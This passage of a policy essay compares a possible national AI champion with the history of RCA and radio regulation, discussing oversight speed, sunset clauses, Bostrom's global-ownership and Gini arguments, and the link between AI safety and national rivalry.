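AI progress is also speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Even if the pace stopped rising, nine years at the new rate would bring about as much progress as eighteen at the old one. A court order issued then would apply to an industry that no longer resembled the one described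 in the complaint.

The long delay did limited harm in radio because RCA's position weakened in the meantime, as the Fleming patent expired, short waves made new stations cheap, and small firms took most of the receiver market. Most of this correction came from competitors. If a government suppressed its AI champion's competitors, it would remove the fastest remedy for the champion's mistakes and leave only the slow one.

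The government can act quickly to stop something, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off an Anthropic model for 19 days. Deciding what a dominant company must share, with whom and at what price is much harder.

Bostrom accepts that ordinary rule-making will be too slow if AI improves very fast. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which depends on commanders' judgement and cannot be run from a rulebook. He proposes keeping the company and government in close contact through regular meetings with senior officials, government representatives inside the company or a permanent oversight board. This would be faster but, as he acknowledges, a great deal would depend on the particular people in charge. Hooper's control over RCA worked the same way, through letters, conversations and his trust in Young. It failed when RCA took in Westinghouse without first getting the government's official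 agreement, even though Young had promised Hooper that it would.

A better protection is to set an end date at the start. SEMATECH's board voted in 1994 to stop taking federal money after 1996, and the AGI consortium proposed in Pham's Hamiltonian Journal essay would close unless Congress renewed it every five years. RCA's founders set no date for a review. But even when a replacement is planned from the start, renegotiation can be slow. Intelsat's members signed a temporary agreement in August 1964 knowing that they would have to replace it, and the replacement did not take effect until February 1973. The draft treaty in Forethought's 2026 note would require a permanent arrangement within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If AGI changes the balance of power as much as the note predicts, five years may be far too long, because by then the country with the most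 votes and data centres might have little reason to give anything up.

### Ownership, the public and safety

RCA's American ownership brought the public direct radio links that did not depend on British cables, and the cable companies cut their rates. Shipowners and rival manufacturers did less well. American ownership determined who received RCA's profits and who sat on its board, but it did not oblige the company to serve Americans fairly.

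Bostrom questions whether national ownership is fair. He would let people and governments all over the world buy shares in AI companies, because most of humanity will live with the results. RCA limited all foreigners together to 20 percent of its votes. Bostrom suggests a limit of perhaps 20 percent for each country, so five foreign countries could in principle own an entire company.

Bostrom supports this using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they owned an AI project in equal shares and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings today is 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, ownership would be slightly more equal in a project open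 to investors everywhere than in one that belonged to the American public.

A private champion modeled on RCA would do worse than either. If only Americans could own it, the coefficient would be above 0.96, because Americans do not own shares equally. The richest 1 percent of Americans hold 54 percent of the country's publicly traded shares, according to Bostrom's figures. Sanders's plan for a public fund would at least spread the returns among all Americans.

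But wide ownership does not necessarily mean wide control. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the founders could hold the most powerful class. If they owned 1 percent of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are illustrations and that votes should ideally be widely spread too, but founders who already control their companies have little reason to agree to that.

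His other argument is that foreign shareholders would make conflict less likely. A Chinese or Saudi investor who expected to profit from an American company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it, and wealthy investors at home would resist a government seizure. To reassure foreigners further, Bostrom would have the US government promise not to nationalise the company, and he might even let groups of foreign countries switch off its data centres if the government broke that promise. Washington seems very unlikely to accept that. He admits that shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects today. The Fable 5 order gives them another reason to continue, because a foreign shareholder in Anthropic would have lost the use of its best models that June while keeping a claim on its profits.

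British Marconi's experience suggests a more modest way to keep foreigners on good terms. It gave up its shares in the American business but got cash, patent rights, alternators at close to cost and a share of the transatlantic traffic. Access to the technology mattered more to it than ownership. Countries worried about American AI might likewise prefer guaranteed access to the technology over owning shares, although they would have to trust the government behind the guarantee to keep it.

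None of these ownership plans makes the technology safe. A model's safety depends on how its developers train it, how well they test it, and whether criminals or hostile states can steal or misuse it. An American-owned model can have the same hidden flaws as a foreign one. The government was concerned about a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, which was made by an American company with American founders in control.

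National control can help with some dangers, since a government can vet staff, protect a company against foreign spies and keep a dangerous model out of an enemy's hands. But it can make matters worse if officials treat safety and national advantage as the same goal. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for conflating the two. If American companies say both that AI could be catastrophic and that the United States must stay ahead of China, Chinese officials may see every American safety rule as an attempt to hold their country back. They would then rush their own companies, leaving both sides less time for testing. The Review prefers a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that the United States use its lead to set up an international AI safety body that could include China. Such a body would face severe political obstacles, as the Review accepts, but it would at least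 deal with the danger directly.

Radio at sea became safer mainly through rules that applied to every company, such as the ship acts and the Berlin treaty. Both American Marconi, which had British shareholders, and its successor RCA had to obey them. But no rule made RCA sell vacuum tubes to its rivals' customers, and it withheld the tubes until 1922.
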